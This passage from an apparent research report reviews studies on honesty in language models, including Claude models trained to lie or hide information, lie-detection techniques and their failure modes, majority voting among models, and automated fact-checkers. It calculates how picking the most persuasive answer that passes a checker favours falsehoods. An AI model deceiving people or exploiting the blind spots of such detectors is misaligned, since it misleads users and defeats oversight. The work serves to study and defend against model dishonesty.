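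Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found a similar pattern in five settings where Claude models made false statements despite signs that they had the correct information. In three of the settings, the researchers had trained the models to lie or hide something. Training on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

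How often a batch of samples contains the truth therefore depends on the model's recent training as well as its knowledge. The Old Bailey prosecutors may be an example, since they recognised some of their inventions as false when questioned. For such a model, a modest amount of retraining might help more than drawing a very large number of samples. However, none of these experiments scored the recovered answers for persuasiveness, and a list of correct facts about Tiananmen Square is not in itself a convincing argument.

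Models did fairly well at judging their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their earlier answers as if another model had written them, the models spotted the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a dishonest model judging its own statements had an 82% chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. The chance was 88% when a version trained for honesty did so.

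Such detectors look for statements the model believes to be false, so they can miss false statements it believes to be true. They can also fail on unfamiliar text. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a change in the data can make a detector flag so many honest answers that reviewing them all becomes impractical.

### Voting on what is true

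Listeners are poor judges of accuracy, as the political conversations showed, so developers need another way to recognise true answers. A simple one is to ask several models, or one model several times, and take the majority answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification*, using five models and yes-or-no questions whose answers could not be conveniently checked. They collected 25 answers per question and tried plain majorities, votes weighted by confidence, and choosing whichever answer was more popular than the models had predicted. None of these methods reliably beat a single answer. The work also appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

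On 100 reading questions, majority voting lifted one model from 74% to 80% and changed the other four by about 2 points at most. On 35 very hard questions, the models were right 10% to 28% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give. When most answers are wrong, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The individual scores are rough because there were so few questions, but the pattern held across the different kinds of question.

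Voting fails because the errors are alike. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) gives a formula, which it credits to Bay and Yearick, for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.5, 25 votes are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

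A majority vote among models can miss correct answers that some of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer to 98.4% of multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% somewhat overstates the group's ability, because 15 models choosing among a few options will sometimes include the right one by luck.

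*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none improved on a plain majority vote. However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, agreement between independently trained models can select answers better than reward models that score each step of the reasoning. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes.

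Another drawback of voting on complete answers is that it favours common answers, and the true and persuasive one is often rare. In the city charge example, a vote would return the dull accurate answer, which makes up 68% of the pool. Votes are better suited to checking single claims. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement only as a warning that a question needs a search, a tool or a person.

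### How good are automated fact-checkers?

A checker does much better when given good evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of claims with each rating that a model finds and how often it is right when it gives that rating. A perfect score is 1. Standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. Reasoning barely helped and web search helped moderately, but giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score to 0.90.

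These summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the database covered the claims being tested. The high score therefore shows that models can use a fact-check a professional has already written. If a persuader has just invented a hospital figure, such a fact-check will seldom exist. The models were also from early 2025 or before, and choosing among six labels is harder than separating true from false.

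More recent checkers do better on a narrower task, deciding whether a supplied document supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results for 29,320 claims in a public benchmark. The leading systems reach about 79.5% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing would score 50%. Two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested separately each kept about 89% of supported claims but missed a third of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models, caught 77% of unsupported claims but kept only 82% of supported ones. They sell this system, but they have published its verdicts so that others can check the score.

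All three checkers caught the smallest share of unsupported claims in summaries of full-length news articles, where many of the errors were single wrong details in otherwise accurate text. A careful persuader might write this kind of text. The two commercial models caught 33% and 37% of the unsupported claims, and the combined system caught 58%, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time. These percentages are rough because the summaries contained only 57 unsupported claims.

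### When the checker lets falsehoods through

The earlier example assumed a perfect truth check on 1,000 answers, 100 of them true. A check that keeps 89% of true answers and passes a third of false ones would let through 89 true answers and 300 false ones. If persuasiveness is independent of truth, the most persuasive answer that passes is true only 23% of the time, compared with 10% without the check.

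The falsehoods that fool a checker may also be the ones that fool people, since both may respond to a plausible figure and a confident source. Suppose the false answers that pass the check are on average half a standard deviation more persuasive than the true ones. The most persuasive answer that passes is then true about 6% of the time, less often than an answer drawn at random from the original 1,000. The check removes two-thirds of the falsehoods, but selecting for persuasiveness favors those that remain.

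Generating more answers cannot fix this. In the independent case, 23% of the answers that pass are true however many the model writes, and in the second case the winner becomes even less likely to be true as the batch grows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such a ceiling in programming, where a limited set of tests served as the checker and a fuller set showed which programs were right. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of the programs that passed the limited tests were wrong. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten.

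Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed. One reason to expect this is that weaker models produce fewer true answers and more false ones for the checker to pass by mistake. If only 1% of the 1,000 answers were true, about 9 true and 330 false ones would pass, so fewer than 3% of the passing answers would be true.

A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With independent checkers that have the same error rates, the share of true answers among those that pass would rise from 23% with one checker to 44% with two and 68% with three. Real checkers share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. With the error rates of Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system, the share would be 29%.

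The same imperfect checker is much more useful on single claims, because most claims are true to begin with. In the conversation with 22.5 claims, 70% of them accurate, redrawing each claim until it passes would raise accuracy to 86% and reduce the number of false claims from nearly seven to about three. This would take about 31 claim draws. Only about one conversation in 28 would be free of false claims, and some of the improvement could disappear if the developer then picked the most persuasive claim that passed at each point.
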